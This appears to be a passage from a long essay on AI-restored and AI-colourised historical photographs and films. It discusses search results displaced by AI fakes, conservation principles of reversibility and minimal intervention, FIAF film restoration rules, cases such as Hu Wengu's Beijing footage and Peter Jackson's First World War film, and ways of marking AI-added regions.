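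Only a few of Robert Capa's photographs of the Normandy landings in June 1944 survive. By the usual account, which some researchers dispute, a laboratory accident destroyed the rest. Múlt-kor's *Mesterséges intelligenciával pótolták Robert Capa megsemmisült normandiai fotóit* (2026) reports that the American conceptual artist Phillip Toledano has used AI to recreate the lost pictures. Toledano harmed no negatives, but viewers cannot compare his images with the originals. Some of the "lost" photographs may never have existed if the researchers who doubt the accident are right.

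An original can survive without helping someone who is looking at the copy. Taylor (2026), in *AI-Altered Family Photos*, describes how Jen Schaefer, a professional genealogist, discovered that a stranger had used AI to dramatically alter photographs of Schaefer's grandparents and had uploaded the results to Find a Grave, a website of memorial pages. Schaefer could tell that the images were wrong, but a distant cousin who found the memorial page first would probably have no reason to look for another version.

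### Displacement in search results

In September 2023, the first picture in Google's results for "tank man" was an AI-generated selfie of a man in front of a tank. The name refers to the unidentified protester who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. 404 Media's *First Google Search Result for Tiananmen Square “Tank Man” Is AI Generated* (2023) traced the selfie to a six-month-old thread on a Reddit forum for users of Midjourney, an image generator. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image of Tiananmen Square’s Tank Man Rises to the Top* (2023), the person who posted it had always been clear that AI had made it, but Google displayed the picture without that information. After 404 Media asked for comment, Google removed the selfie from the panels that summarise a topic.

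Similar cases had come up earlier that year. *Top Google Search Result For 'Johannes Vermeer' Returns An AI-Generated Fake* (Heah, 2023) reports that an imitation painting had become the top result for Edward Hopper. Google took a while to fix this, and by then the imitation was also the featured image in its overview of the artist. The top result for Vermeer then became a version of *Girl with a Pearl Earring* in which the earrings glowed.

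In November 2023, unlabeled AI images of the Hawaiian singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole reached the top of Google's search results. PetaPixel's *Google Search for Singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole Returns AI Images* (2023) notes that they showed him with a guitar, although he was known for playing the ukulele. The OECD's *AI-Generated Images of Singer Israel Kamakawiwoʻole Mislead Google Search Users* (2023) classed one news report as describing a hazard because nobody had yet reported harm.

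The problem continued after 2023. The Daily Dot's *The top search image result for Van Gogh is AI-generated* repeated a user's search in March 2025 and found that an AI portrait from an article in the Spanish publication *El Correo* ranked above two of Van Gogh's own self-portraits in image results. The Daily Dot reported no correction. 404 Media's *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result* describes a search for Hieronymus Bosch in which the first and largest picture was an AI version of *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. Google removed that picture and replied to the reporter.

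These are individual searches that users and journalists happened to notice, so they don't show how often fakes displace genuine pictures in search results. Most of the images were also invented, whereas the portrait is an altered copy of a real record. But altered copies could displace their originals in the same way. Google told 404 Media that its search engine can choose a poor picture whether or not AI was involved, and a sharp colour portrait may well attract more clicks and links than a cracked grey one. The Dutch historian Jo Hedwig Teeuwisse, quoted in eNCA's *Fake AI history photos cloud the past*, has already found AI versions of real old photographs among the fakes that circulate online.

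Google could correct its own panels but could not delete the selfie from the phones of people who had saved it. Each owner could delete their own copy, but nobody knows where all the copies are, and some viewers may still remember the picture after a correction.

Chatbots have made corrections harder to find. *Never Forget, AI Slop Is Polluting 9/11 History on the Internet* (Novak, 2026) describes a fake photograph of Welles Crowther, who helped save at least a dozen people in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. The picture spread widely around the 2026 anniversary, and chatbots firmly described it as real. A suspicious viewer who asked one could therefore become more convinced that the picture was real.

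A defender of the "only a copy" argument can correctly reply that conservators don't apply reversibility to public impressions. Nobody asks a painting conservator to recall every postcard of a botched restoration. But conservators adopted the principle to protect later generations from present mistakes, and those generations will mostly see copies of photographs. An archive that can produce the negative on request protects a researcher who knows to ask for it, but not a cousin who sees only the altered copy on Find a Grave.

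### Two physical repairs that come off

Two projects have used AI on paintings while keeping the additions physically separate. Alex Kachkine, then a graduate student in mechanical engineering at MIT, restored a badly damaged fifteenth-century oil painting with a printed film. According to MIT News' *Have a damaged painting?*, he first cleaned the painting and removed earlier restorers' overpaint, then scanned it and used existing AI algorithms to predict its undamaged appearance. Software mapped the areas that needed filling and the colours they required. Kachkine printed these on thin polymer film, with one layer in colour and a matching layer in white, then aligned the layers by hand and fixed them to the painting with a thin spray of varnish.

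The mask filled 5,612 separate regions with 57,314 colours. Nature Asia (2025) gives its area as 66,205 square millimetres, slightly more than a sheet of A4 paper. Kachkine (2025), in *Physical restoration of a painting with a digitally-constructed mask*, reports that the infilling took 3.5 hours and estimates that this was 66 times faster than conventional retouching, which implies about 230 hours by hand.

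Conservators can dissolve the film with solutions they already use, and can check the mask's digital file to see exactly what Kachkine added. Appelbaum wanted cosmetic additions to meet the highest standard of reversibility, and the mask is a serious attempt to meet it. But the preparation included cleaning, which Appelbaum points out is never reversible because nobody can put back the exact material removed. Here that material included earlier restorers' work. The method is also limited for now to varnished paintings with a smooth surface.

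Some experts would prefer less retouching. Smithsonian Magazine's *Graduate student develops an AI-based approach to restore time-damaged artwork* quotes the chemist Hartmut Kutzke, who suggests that a conservator might instead reattach loose flakes of paint in their original places. He adds that any absolutely necessary retouching should be reversible.

In 1715 workmen trimmed Rembrandt's *The Night Watch* on all four sides to fit a wall in Amsterdam's town hall, and the strips are lost. A small seventeenth-century copy, attributed to Gerrit Lundens, shows the full composition. In 2021 the Rijksmuseum trained neural networks to recreate the missing parts from that copy in Rembrandt's style, printed the results on canvas and mounted them as panels around the painting for a few months. The museum used no adhesive on the painting, so taking the panels down restored the earlier display without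 any solvent.

In both projects the addition is a separate object with an edge. An archive can similarly keep the AI's pixels in their own layer above the untouched scan, so that a viewer can switch them off. Exporting a flattened image merges the two, and anyone who has only that copy can no longer remove the additions. Likewise, a visitor's photograph of the enlarged *Night Watch* still includes the panels, years after the museum removed them.

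### Models trained on a collection

Archives face another irreversible step when developers ask to train models on their holdings. *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) applies conservation's principle of reversibility to these requests. Training software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, so that its output better fits the training material. The influence of any one photograph is spread across weights that many other items have also shaped. According to Lo, an archive usually cannot isolate that influence afterwards, have it removed on demand or verify that it has gone.

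The protocol therefore denies irreversible models access to collections unless the developer can trace outputs to particular archival items and give meaningful credit, and the archive keeps an enforceable contractual right to stop further use. By default, this rules out training general-purpose commercial models. The protocol generally permits retrieval systems, which search the collection when a user asks a question and leave the files under the archive's control. It also permits narrow models trained only or mainly on defined collections, if the archive can shut them down. The model that Sinha and colleagues trained on Harold Taylor's autochromes to remove green stains might qualify.

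Training is irreversible in a different way from applying resin to a pot. The photographs are unharmed and still in the archive, but the archive can no longer reverse its decision to allow their use, for example if a donor's family later objects. Appelbaum's definition covers this loss quite well, because the archive has fewer options than before. A developer could in theory retrain the model without the disputed photographs, but retraining a large model is expensive, and nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded.

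Lo accepts that the developer of a large commercial model is unlikely to agree to destroy it. The archive would then settle for ending new uses of its material and having the material removed from retrieval services. The protocol also does not directly govern public-domain material that is free of donor agreements, community practices and ethical restrictions. A 1910 portrait that the archive has already put online could easily be such material, so the protocol would offer it little protection.

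### What makes a digital copy reversible

An alteration is reversible in a useful sense only if the archive has kept the master file. Staff should make that file read-only and store a second copy elsewhere before anyone opens a working copy in an AI tool. They should also keep the negative or print, since a scan records only what the scanner captured.

The archive also has to confirm that the master file hasn't changed. A checksum can do this if staff recorded it when they made the scan and stored it separately. If the system instead computes a new checksum after a technician has saved over the master, the altered file will pass. MIT's online repository, for example, lists an MD5 checksum beside the manuscript of Kachkine's paper so readers can test whether their download matches. MD5 is adequate for detecting accidental damage, but an archive worried about deliberate substitution should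 use a stronger type, such as SHA-256.

A copy that circulates also needs a link to its master. The Virginia protocol lists citation fields that would work well here: the collection's title and number, a persistent identifier for the item, the name of the holding organisation and an access link. Lo wrote these rules for text that AI systems produce from archival material, such as captions, transcripts and summaries, but an altered photograph needs the same information. Archives can put it in the file's metadata and sign it using a standard such as C2PA. A short version printed in a margin below the picture will survive a screenshot, unless someone crops it out.

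Finally, somebody must be able to correct the copy. This is easiest if the archive hosts the picture at a permanent address and encourages other sites to link to it instead of uploading their own versions. If the travel document surfaces after publication, staff can replace the brown-eyed portrait at that address, explain the change and notify the sites they know about. They cannot reach everyone who saved the old file, so it would have been safer to leave the eyes grey until there was evidence of their colour.

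## Minimal intervention: colourised photographs and upscaled film

An archive that leaves the sitter's eyes grey until it finds evidence of their colour follows the principle of minimal intervention. If the stated purpose is to repair the 1910 portrait, the restorer closes the crack and stops. But old photographs and films have other features that modern viewers may see as faults, such as grain, flicker, hurried movement, silence and a lack of colour. To know where to stop, the restorer has to decide which are damage and which belong to the record.

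In 2007 the film restorer Julia Wallmüller suggested that restorers should repair damage but keep defects, a test that *Reanimating the Archive* (Zhu, 2025) applies to AI. Damage comes from ageing, poor storage or mishandling after the film-makers finished their work. Defects come from the production itself, and include grain and any scratches the camera made during filming. Nobody can apply this test just by looking at the screen, because a scratch from a camera in 1909 may look exactly like one from a projector in 1950.

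### The film archives' rules

Film archives have a similar test in their professional rules. Under the code of ethics that the International Federation of Film Archives used until 2025 (FIAF, 1998), restorers should try "only to complete what is incomplete" and to remove what time, wear and misinformation have added. They should not distort the original materials or their makers' intentions. Archives should show a film as nearly as possible as its first audiences saw it, at the right speed and aspect ratio. They should also record the reasons for any debatable decision and make them available to audiences and researchers.

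A colouriser might reply that a film without colour is incomplete, but a black-and-white film, like the portrait, has lost no colour.

FIAF's full members sign the code and agree to be bound by it. FIAF had 97 full members and 86 associates in October 2025. The code does not bind film studios or people who post videos on YouTube.

FIAF's general assembly voted on a revised code in Montréal in 2025, as BFI's *Inside the Archive #26* reports, and the new text has replaced the old one. The Polish digital-humanities blogger Marcin Wilkowski summarises part of it in *Argumenty przeciwko koloryzowaniu i ożywianiu zdjęć historycznych* (2026), a post against colourising and animating old photographs. According to Wilkowski, members must respect the integrity of their collections and protect them from every form of manipulation, distortion and falsification. The 1998 code included almost the same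 duty, so the revision did not loosen the rule most relevant to colourising. In the US, the Association of Moving Image Archivists (AMIA) also revised its code in 2025. The AMIA code is more flexible and calls for decisions consistent with the creators' intentions "whenever appropriate".

The detailed guidance is in FIAF's *Digital Statement*, a series of technical papers. In the third part, Byrne, Fournier and colleagues (2021), in *The Digital Statement III*, cover digital restoration and its ethics. They sort the marks on a film by where they came from:

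| Mark on the film | Restorers keep it if it comes from | Restorers may remove it if it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hairs in the picture | The camera | The machine that copied the film |
| Unsteady picture | The camera | Copying or scanning |
| Flicker | Filming or the original processing | Later fading or ageing |
| Splices | Editing, trick effects or censorship | Repair of a damaged frame |
| Scratches and dirt | Production, such as cue marks scratched into the negative | Later handling, projection and storage |
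| Grain | The film stock | No case: they keep original grain |

Restorers need to know why a splice was made before they remove it. Georges Méliès made characters vanish by stopping the camera and joining two pieces of film. A program that treats every sudden jump as a sign of missing frames would try to blend the two shots, and the trick would no longer work. In other films, a splice marks the place where a censor removed a shot. Byrne and colleagues therefore allow restorers to remove a splice only when it is obviously a repair. They also advise against the automatic cleaning that some scanners offer, because the archive cannot control in detail what is removed.

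AI tools have particular difficulty with grain. The grains in a black-and-white film are the specks of silver that form the picture, but they change from frame to frame, so software easily misclassifies them as noise. Some commercial restorers strip the grain, clean the picture automatically, and then add artificial grain to bring back the look of film and hide traces of the cleaning. Generative models may also lose real detail along with the noise. A summary of a talk at the 2026 conference of FIAT/IFTA (2026), the television archives' federation, attributes a loss of fine detail to the compressed form in which many of these models process images.

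Byrne and colleagues rule out five procedures in all circumstances:

- adding colour to a film that its makers produced and released in black and white, which they call vandalism
- computing new frames
- painting in missing parts of a picture without using information from that frame or its neighbours
- artificially sharpening or softening the picture
- removing grain or generating artificial grain.

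A typical AI "restoration" on YouTube breaks at least three of these rules. However, the rules only define what may be called restoration, and a film that breaks them can still be worthwhile. Byrne and colleagues call such films derivative works. Their examples are Giorgio Moroder's 1984 version of *Metropolis* and Peter Jackson's *They Shall Not Grow Old*, both of which publicists promoted as restorations. They care about the label because most viewers cannot tell a restored film from a derivative one, and future viewers will probably know only the digital version.

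### Restoring the film or the scene

These rules assume that the restorer wants to bring back the film as its first audiences saw it. The Museum of Modern Art in New York has the same goal, according to Brenton Film's *Some Principles of Film Restoration*. Pursuing this goal can mean accepting less detail than the archive's material contains. Byrne and colleagues warn that a high-resolution scan of a camera negative is sharper than any print the public saw, and can reveal the wires and painted backdrops behind special effects.

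The film restorer Serge Bromberg, whom Zhu discusses, has described a different aim, which is to show what the camera operator saw. Grain and missing colour are obstacles to that aim, so removing the grain and adding colour could count as the minimum intervention needed. This is probably the best theoretical defence of AI upscaling, but it also shows a limit of the minimal intervention principle, because a restorer can justify extensive changes by choosing an ambitious aim.

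But there is much less evidence of what was in front of the camera than of how the film looked on screen. Surviving prints and other films from the same studio can show how it looked on screen. Black-and-white footage doesn't record the colour of a coat or what happened between two exposures.

Correcting the speed of a film is a large change that counts as restoration. Early cameramen mostly worked at 16 to 22 frames a second, and people in their films scurry when a projector runs at the modern 24. Slowing the film down restores the original pace. Digital cinema projectors support only 24, 25, 30, 48, 50 and 60 frames a second. Showing each frame three times lets a film shot at 16 run at 48, or one shot at 20 run at 60. But 18 does not divide evenly into any of the supported speeds, so some frames of a film shot at 18 have to stay on the screen longer than others, and the movement may stutter.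 Adding computed frames makes the movement smoother, but Byrne and colleagues prefer the stutter because the repeated frames are all genuine.

Adding colour can also be restoration. Silent-era studios often dyed whole scenes or coloured prints by hand or with stencils. Restorers may reproduce these colours if they have a print to copy or comparable films from the same studio and period. Byrne and colleagues recommend leaving the film uncoloured if there is no such evidence. Bringing back faded dyes in later colour films is restoration too. *Exploring Experimental Machine Learning in Film Restoration* (2025) reports that custom-trained models can do this even without a direct reference, although someone still has to check the colours for accuracy.

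Cinemas usually provided live music for silent films, so adding a piano score brings a modern screening closer to the original one. Adding hoofbeats, traffic and voices to street footage is riskier, because viewers may mistake them for sounds recorded in the street. FIAF's *Technical Commission Resources* lists a part of the *Digital Statement* covering sound as forthcoming.

### Shiryaev's Lumière and city films

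In February 2020 the YouTuber Denis Shiryaev posted a new version of *L'Arrivée d'un train en gare de La Ciotat*, the Lumière brothers' film of a train pulling into a station, first shown in 1896. He had used AI to enlarge it to 4K resolution and raise it to 60 frames a second. He went on to make versions of early city films, including street scenes that a Swedish company had shot in New York in 1911, and also added colour and sound to these. In his notes to the New York video, he warned viewers that the colours were there for atmosphere and not historical data.

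Shiryaev's company, Neural Love, regarded removing scratches, dust and noise as restoration, and upscaling and colourising as adaptation of the original, which is close to the distinction archivists make. The art historian Emily Mark-FitzGerald objected in 2020 that colourising encourages people to treat photographs as an uncomplicated window on the past.

Many others followed Shiryaev. By late 2022 YouTube had hundreds, perhaps thousands, of AI versions of early films, according to Ljungbäck in *Artificial Intelligence, Film Restoration, and Early Cinema*. Most were street scenes and travel films, but hobbyists had also started on fiction, including *The Great Train Robbery* (1903) and Lois Weber's *Shoes* (1916). Ljungbäck organised an open discussion of these AI versions at AMIA's conference in Pittsburgh that year, and more than sixty archivists, restorers, academics and others came.

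The strongest critics there argued that the tools add guesswork to every second of film, so nobody can trust the result as a picture of the past. Some also felt that the videos misrepresent what professional restorers do. The hobbyists, some of whom think Jackson went too far, say they only enhance what is already in the image, to make it more pleasant to watch. That is a fair description of removing dirt, but not of adding computed frames, which were not in the original film.

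The hobbyists have a stronger case when they criticise what archives have put online. Ljungbäck points out that many early films have been available only as small files made from VHS copies of bootleg 16 mm prints. Viewers who compare such a file with an AI version will naturally think the AI version looks better. Archives could meet much of the demand for better-looking films with good scans at the right speed, which would be sharper than the VHS copies and contain no invented detail.

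### "Beijing 100 Years Ago"

The best-documented amateur case is a ten-minute film that Hu Wengu, an artist with no background in archival restoration, posted on the Chinese video site Bilibili in May 2020. In the title, he said he had used AI to restore images of Beijing from 100 years ago. The footage came from the *Archives de la Planète*, for which the French banker Albert Kahn paid photographers and cameramen to record life in more than 50 countries between 1908 and 1931. Zhu reports that Hu's version drew over 25 million views across several platforms. The state media outlets *People's Daily* and CCTV News reposted it with praise.

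Hu used four programs. DAIN raised the frame rate from 6–8 frames a second to 60, generating at least 52 of every 60 frames. The starting rate is far below the usual 16 to 22, so Hu's copy may already have lost many of the original frames. ESRGAN enlarged and sharpened the picture, DeOldify coloured it, and VirtualDub reduced the noise. Hu also added music.

He was open about much of this. He explained his reasons at the start of the video, listed his tools in the comments, and included three clips showing the original beside the new version. A professional restorer would also have recorded the reasons for each subjective decision, which nobody can do for colours that a network generated automatically.

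DeOldify coloured most people's clothes purple, with some red or yellow hems, although the Qing authorities strictly regulated such dyes and they were rarely available. One market scene is full of purple clothing. A historian who trusted these colours would draw false conclusions about who could wear what in the last years of the empire.

Hu also introduced errors unrelated to AI. He dated the footage to 1920 and credited a Canadian film-maker, but Albert Dutertre, a Frenchman whom Kahn had hired, shot it in 1909. Viewers pointed out in the comments that nearly all the men wore the queue, a long plait that the Qing dynasty had imposed and that fell out of use after the dynasty ended in 1912. Hu kept his title, and almost every news outlet that covered the film repeated it.

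Kahn's love of colour photography supports Hu's case. The collection had 72,000 colour photographs by 1931, and Zhu thinks it reasonable to infer that Kahn would have filmed in colour if he could have. The inference is sound, but the process Kahn loved recorded the colours in front of the camera. His photographer Stéphane Passet took colour photographs in Beijing only a few years after Dutertre's visit, and anyone colourising the film could have used them to check the colours of the clothes.

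Zhu does not hold Hu to full professional standards, and credits him with bringing a neglected film to a huge audience. Zhu also concludes that it is far too early to hand such work entirely to AI.

### *They Shall Not Grow Old*

Peter Jackson had far more money, time and historical help for *They Shall Not Grow Old* (2018). The Imperial War Museum and 14-18 NOW, the British arts programme for the First World War centenary, commissioned him to make the film from the museum's footage. His team slowed the footage to a natural pace, added computed frames to bring it up to 24 a second, and coloured it. They could check the khaki against surviving uniforms. Lip-readers worked out what some of the soldiers were saying, and actors spoke the words. Recorded interviews with veterans served as the narration, and the opening and closing parts of the film stayed in black and white.

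Even with careful research, raising the frame rate replaces a lot of film. If a computer converts footage shot at 16 frames a second to 24 evenly spaced frames a second, only 8 of those 24 fall exactly on an original exposure, and the computer has to make the other 16.

Other changes had no basis in the footage. David Walsh, the former head of the museum's film department, described Jackson's changes at a 2019 FIAF symposium in Lausanne. Horak reports in *FIAF Symposium* that the team replaced houses with green trees in one scene to improve the composition, and repainted many explosions to make them bigger. According to Walsh, the team redesigned some part of the picture in nearly every scene.

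Horak, a former director of the UCLA Film & Television Archive, accepts adding colour as a decision but calls the repainting, which replaced houses with trees, outright falsification. He would have no objection if Jackson had presented the film as art, but Jackson insisted on calling it a restored documentary. Jackson defended the colour by saying that the soldiers had seen the war in colour. That is true, but it does not justify painting trees where the soldiers saw houses.

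The comparison with Beijing suggests that expertise does not solve the problem. Jackson's researchers almost certainly got more colours right than DeOldify did, but his artists also removed buildings, which Hu is not known to have done. Research makes additions more accurate, but restorers can limit how many they make only by deciding to stop.

Caroline Fournier of the Swiss film archive, who later co-wrote the third part of the *Digital Statement*, suggested a compromise at the same symposium. Archives could make an archival version of a film for long-term preservation and a popular version for the market. Each version would have its own stated purpose, and archives could alter the popular one more without replacing the archival one.

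### The case for colourising

Colourisers argue that colour brings viewers closer to the past, that this closeness helps them understand it, and that the errors are small or openly admitted. The best of them look for evidence before they paint. Jordan Lloyd, a British colouriser, and Marina Amaral, a Brazilian one who published *The Colour of Time* with the historian Dan Jones in 2018, consult specialists and look up uniforms, medals, advertisements and surviving objects. Both describe their pictures as companions to the originals rather than replacements for them.

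Viewers often report that colour and smooth motion make them feel closer to the past. One person commented on Hu's video that the camera felt like a tunnel through time, connecting people a century apart. Such comments are sincere, but they come from people who liked the video enough to write. They also don't show how much of the effect came from colour and how much from smoother motion, sharper faces and music.

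Luke McKernan, a film historian who was then the British Library's lead curator of news and moving images, rejected the claim altogether. Writing about Jackson's film, he argued that colourising widens the gap between now and then, and creates difference rather than immediacy. This does not match how audiences reacted to Hu's film. His argument is more convincing when applied to the record itself, because each added colour takes the picture further from what the camera recorded, even if viewers feel closer to the past.

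Evidence that colour helps people understand history is thin, because researchers have mostly tested other things. Wichmann, Sharpe and Gegenfurtner (2002), in *The Contributions of Color to Recognition Memory for Natural Scenes*, found that people were 5 to 10 percent better at recognising scenes they had seen in colour than in black and white. The advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the scenes unnatural colours. This is good evidence that colour helps memory, but a wrong colour that looks natural, such as green for a dress that was really red, would probably be as memorable as the right one.

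Colour may also change what people pay attention to. *Monochrome Forests and Colorful Trees* (Lee, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments with pictures of consumer products. In one, participants imagined renting a radio at a campsite that could receive only one station. Those who saw colour pictures were more likely to choose an expensive model with preset buttons they could not use. The researchers concluded that black and white draws attention to essential features and colour to secondary ones. The experiments used pictures of products, not historical images, but the result is a reason to doubt that a more vivid picture always informs viewers better.

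A better argument concerns access. Ljungbäck suggests that AI versions may be the first early films many people see, and that archivists should use this interest to teach them about the originals. The queue in the Beijing film supports this. Ordinary viewers, who might never have watched the untouched footage, looked closely enough to find an error in the date. But their correction did not reach most of the audience, because the news reports had already copied the title.

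A feeling of presence can also make viewers less likely to ask whether a scene was staged. The longest sequence in the Beijing film shows a man leaving his house and greeting people in the street with a series of bows. Zhu notes that the man walks straight to the centre of the frame, and suspects that the cameraman staged the scene to collect examples of Chinese manners.

Whether the errors are small depends on the object and on the colouriser. An expert can often establish the colour of a regimental uniform, a flag or a brand of soap, but nobody can establish the colour of an unknown woman's dress. Careful colourisers admit this, and their mistakes may matter little in a picture for general readers. Automatic tools colour the uniform and the dress without making this distinction, and the finished picture does not show which colour is based on evidence. Shiryaev gave a clear warning about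 his colours in the notes beneath the video, but copies can easily circulate without those notes.

Colourisers can fairly respond that black and white also misleads people, by making the past look grey and remote. Wilkowski similarly concedes that even original colours are partly an interpretation, and that digitisation already turns a complicated object into a flat file. But everyone knows that a black-and-white photograph leaves out colour, while viewers of a colourised one may well believe that a particular dress was green.

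Wilkowski gathered more than 40 arguments against colourising and animating photographs, on grounds ranging from law to computer science. The strongest for minimal intervention is that neither a lack of colour nor stillness is a fault in a photograph, so a restorer repairs nothing by adding colour or movement. Wilkowski also argues that platforms reward reach and engagement, which turns varied records into attractive pictures that all look alike. This argument is persuasive about anonymous pages that post hundreds of AI images, but less so about Lloyd and Amaral, whose research takes far longer than running an automatic tool.

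### Plausibility as the aim

Some restorers think the profession should change its aim. Andreose, Lis and Toniato (2025) argue in *Plausibility is All You Need* that words such as authenticity and fidelity no longer work once AI creates frames that never existed. They propose plausibility instead, meaning that an image keeps up the illusion of continuous movement without being presented as historically true. They call the process regeneration to distinguish it from restoration.

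The researchers tested the idea on 19 seconds of *The Rival Sculptors*, an American short film from 1911 that the Cineteca di Bologna preserves. The film had scratches, missing frames and irregular motion. They cut out the badly damaged frames and used two open-source programs, RIFE and FILM, to compute replacements from the good frames on either side. They then compared the new frames with their neighbours and adjusted the settings where the join was visible.

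The programs' success depended more on how predictable the movement was than on how many frames were missing. When people or the camera moved smoothly in one direction, the programs could fill gaps of several frames. Erratic gestures produced ghostly double edges, and in one computed frame the main character's face became unrecognisable while an arm and a heel seemed to melt. RIFE gave smoother movement but blurred fine detail, while FILM kept more of the grain but sometimes bent shapes. Combining the two gave the best results. Where a whole fragment of the film was missing, the programs produced smooth pictures that did not fit the story.

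Andreose and colleagues judged these results by eye, and they argue that plausibility is something a viewer feels. This makes plausibility a weak standard for a record. A computed frame passes if nobody notices it, so the inventions that are hardest to detect pass most easily. Wilkowski's objection that colourising blurs the difference between truth and probability also applies here.

The method also starts by intervening more than it needs to. A badly damaged frame may still show the position of a hand, and replacing the whole frame removes that evidence from the new version. Jumps in the film can also be evidence. Byrne and colleagues object to filling them with computed frames partly because a jump may show where someone cut a shot, removed a title or censored a scene.

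The proposal is more reasonable for fiction than for documentary footage. *The Rival Sculptors* is a drama, and an audience that repeatedly loses track of the story misses much of what its makers intended. Andreose and colleagues accept that restorers should disclose generated passages and should not distort the historical context, though they add that disclosure "need not undermine the aesthetic experience". Under those conditions, a regenerated version could be useful for public screenings while the archive keeps the untouched scan. Dutertre's Beijing footage is valuable because it shows what real people did, and the same treatment would invent their movements.

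Ulrich Rüdel, another co-author of the third part of the *Digital Statement*, has drafted a proposal on AI restoration with the media scholar Franziska Heller and the archivist Tom Vincent. They call it the Shiryaev Memorandum, apparently after the YouTuber. Deutsche Kinemathek's *The End of Authenticity, or A Sea Change in Film Restoration* (2026), which announces a talk by the three in October 2026, describes the October 2025 draft as an argument for a separate ethical framework for AI restoration. They see both opportunities and severe risks in the new tools, for professionals and the wider public.

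Under the existing rules, most of what Shiryaev did does not count as restoration, but the rules are less clear about ordinary repairs. The 2021 rules require a restorer who paints in a missing part to use information from the same frame or its neighbours. An AI model that fills a scratch uses those frames, but it also uses what it learned from thousands of other pictures, and the rules do not specify how much of the repair may come from that learning.

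## Distinguishability: marking what was added

The restorer can at least show viewers where a repair is, however much of it comes from a model's training. Painting conservators have done this for decades with a technique called *tratteggio*, Italian for "hatching".

### Hatched retouching

In *tratteggio*, the restorer fills a loss with closely spaced lines of watercolour, according to a dictionary entry from Palazzo Spinelli, a Florentine restoration school. Brandi's institute in Rome adopted the method, and many other Italian restorers followed. In its classic form the lines run vertically, whatever direction the painter's brush took, and each line is a single pure colour, so a brown sleeve might consist of separate red, yellow and green strokes.

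The strokes blend from a few steps back. Normal eyesight can separate details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart, so strokes half a millimetre wide merge at roughly 1.7 metres. A visitor three metres away sees a complete Madonna, but at half a metre sees a patch of stripes in the Madonna's sleeve and knows where the old paint ends.

The mark is part of the work, covers exactly the area of the addition, and needs no caption. It does depend a little on convention, since someone who has never heard of hatched retouching will see that the patch differs from the paint around it but may not know what the stripes mean. *The tecnhiques of chromatic reintegration*, a historical review of retouching methods, concludes that conservators of different nationalities may practise the same technique differently. Editors of damaged texts use square brackets for much the same purpose.

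When nothing shows what a lost area looked like, restorers can use a related method called chromatic abstraction, which builds up a neutral tone from a few basic colours without drawing any shapes. Restorers used it on Cimabue's crucifix in Florence after the flood of 1966 stripped away much of the paint. The patches suit the surrounding colours, but viewers can still tell them apart from Cimabue's paint.

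For an AI addition, the corresponding questions are who can see the mark, from how far away, and how precisely it shows where the addition is. A fill that shows only under an ultraviolet lamp can meet AIC's 1994 code, but most people who see a digital copy have only a phone to examine it with.

Detection software is a poor substitute for the lamp. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) built a prototype social-media feed with an automatic AI detector and tested the detector on 400 images. The detector caught 73 percent of fully generated images but only 35 percent of genuine photographs partly edited with AI. It also gave each image a single score, which did not show where the edit was.

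### Five marks on a rebuilt eye

Suppose damp has destroyed the left eye in the 1910 portrait and a model has painted a new one. The file is 2,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, and the new eye fills a patch of 200 by 100 pixels, a third of one percent of the picture. The archive publishes the image with a mark to show that the eye was added. Other people then crop the image to the face, repost the file without its web page, shrink it to 400 pixels wide, or print it. Whether the mark survives each of these changes depends on how the archive attached it.

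| Mark | Cropping | Reposting | Shrinking | Printing | Locates the eye? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption on the web page | Lost with a copied picture | Lost | No effect on the page | Lost unless printed too | Yes, if the wording does |
| Watermark in a corner, or border | Lost | Survives | Small lettering becomes unreadable | Survives | No |
| Source and result side by side in one file | Lost | Survives | Survives, with less detail | Survives | Yes, if the viewer compares them |
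| Outline drawn around the eye | Survives | Survives | Survives only if thick | Survives if it contrasts in grey | Yes |
| Separate map of the model's uncertainty | Lost | Lost | Small areas blur together | Lost unless printed too | Only where the model's guesses varied |

A caption has room for the most information, such as a note that the left eye is a guess, the name of the tool and a link to the scan. But it is the easiest mark to lose, because saving a picture from a web page doesn't save the words beside it. Marks in file data can carry the same information, but a viewer needs software to read them.

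A watermark is more likely to stay with the image as it is shared, but lettering 40 pixels high in the original file is only 8 pixels high once the image is shrunk to a fifth of its original height. Moving the lettering across the face protects it from cropping but hides genuine parts of the photograph.

The outline comes closest to hatching, since it is in the picture and at the place of the addition. But it is hard to choose a width that works at every size. If the portrait is reduced to a fifth of its width, a 2-pixel line shrinks to less than half a pixel and fades into its surroundings. A 10-pixel line is still 2 pixels wide after the reduction, but it looks heavy in the full-size portrait. The outline can also be erased with the same kind of tool that rebuilt the eye, so visible marks protect mainly against careless copying and much less against deceit.

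An uncertainty map displays the results of the repeated-runs test by colouring each pixel according to how much it varies between runs. Like the test, it can't detect invented details that stay the same in every run. It would mark a varying iris as doubtful, but a consistent eyelid would appear safe even though the model invented both. The map is therefore useful alongside an outline, but it is a bad replacement for one.

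Outlines of altered regions also depend on who draws them. LeeYouk asked 15 creators to prepare three posts each, using pictures related to the conflict between the United States and Iran, and gave them an optional tool for marking the AI-altered regions. Six creators marked nearly all of a picture that was entirely AI-generated, three marked part of it, and six marked nothing. On an AI-enhanced photograph of graves, four marked nearly everything, four marked part and seven marked nothing. They also disagreed about what the AI had done to the photograph. Six chose colour recalibration, three chose visual enhancement, and two chose audio cleanup, which cannot apply to a still image.

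An archive has a better option because it holds the unaltered master. Software can compare the output with the master pixel by pixel and outline every area that has changed by more than a small amount, so the technician doesn't have to notice or remember each change.

### Whole-image labels and a vanished brooch

Most platforms and many archives use a simpler mark, a single label for the whole picture. On the portrait, "AI-altered" would be accurate, but it wouldn't distinguish the invented eye from the genuine collar. A costume historian might reject good evidence about the collar, while a relative who assumes that the AI only removed some dust might accept the eye as real.

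Creators know that viewers may read such labels too broadly. One creator whom LeeYouk interviewed used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout but did not disclose it, partly because they worried that viewers would think the whole post was AI-generated. Meta's first label had a similar problem. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), the company changed "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that the label had wrongly flagged their pictures. The new label is harder to call false because it gives viewers so little information.

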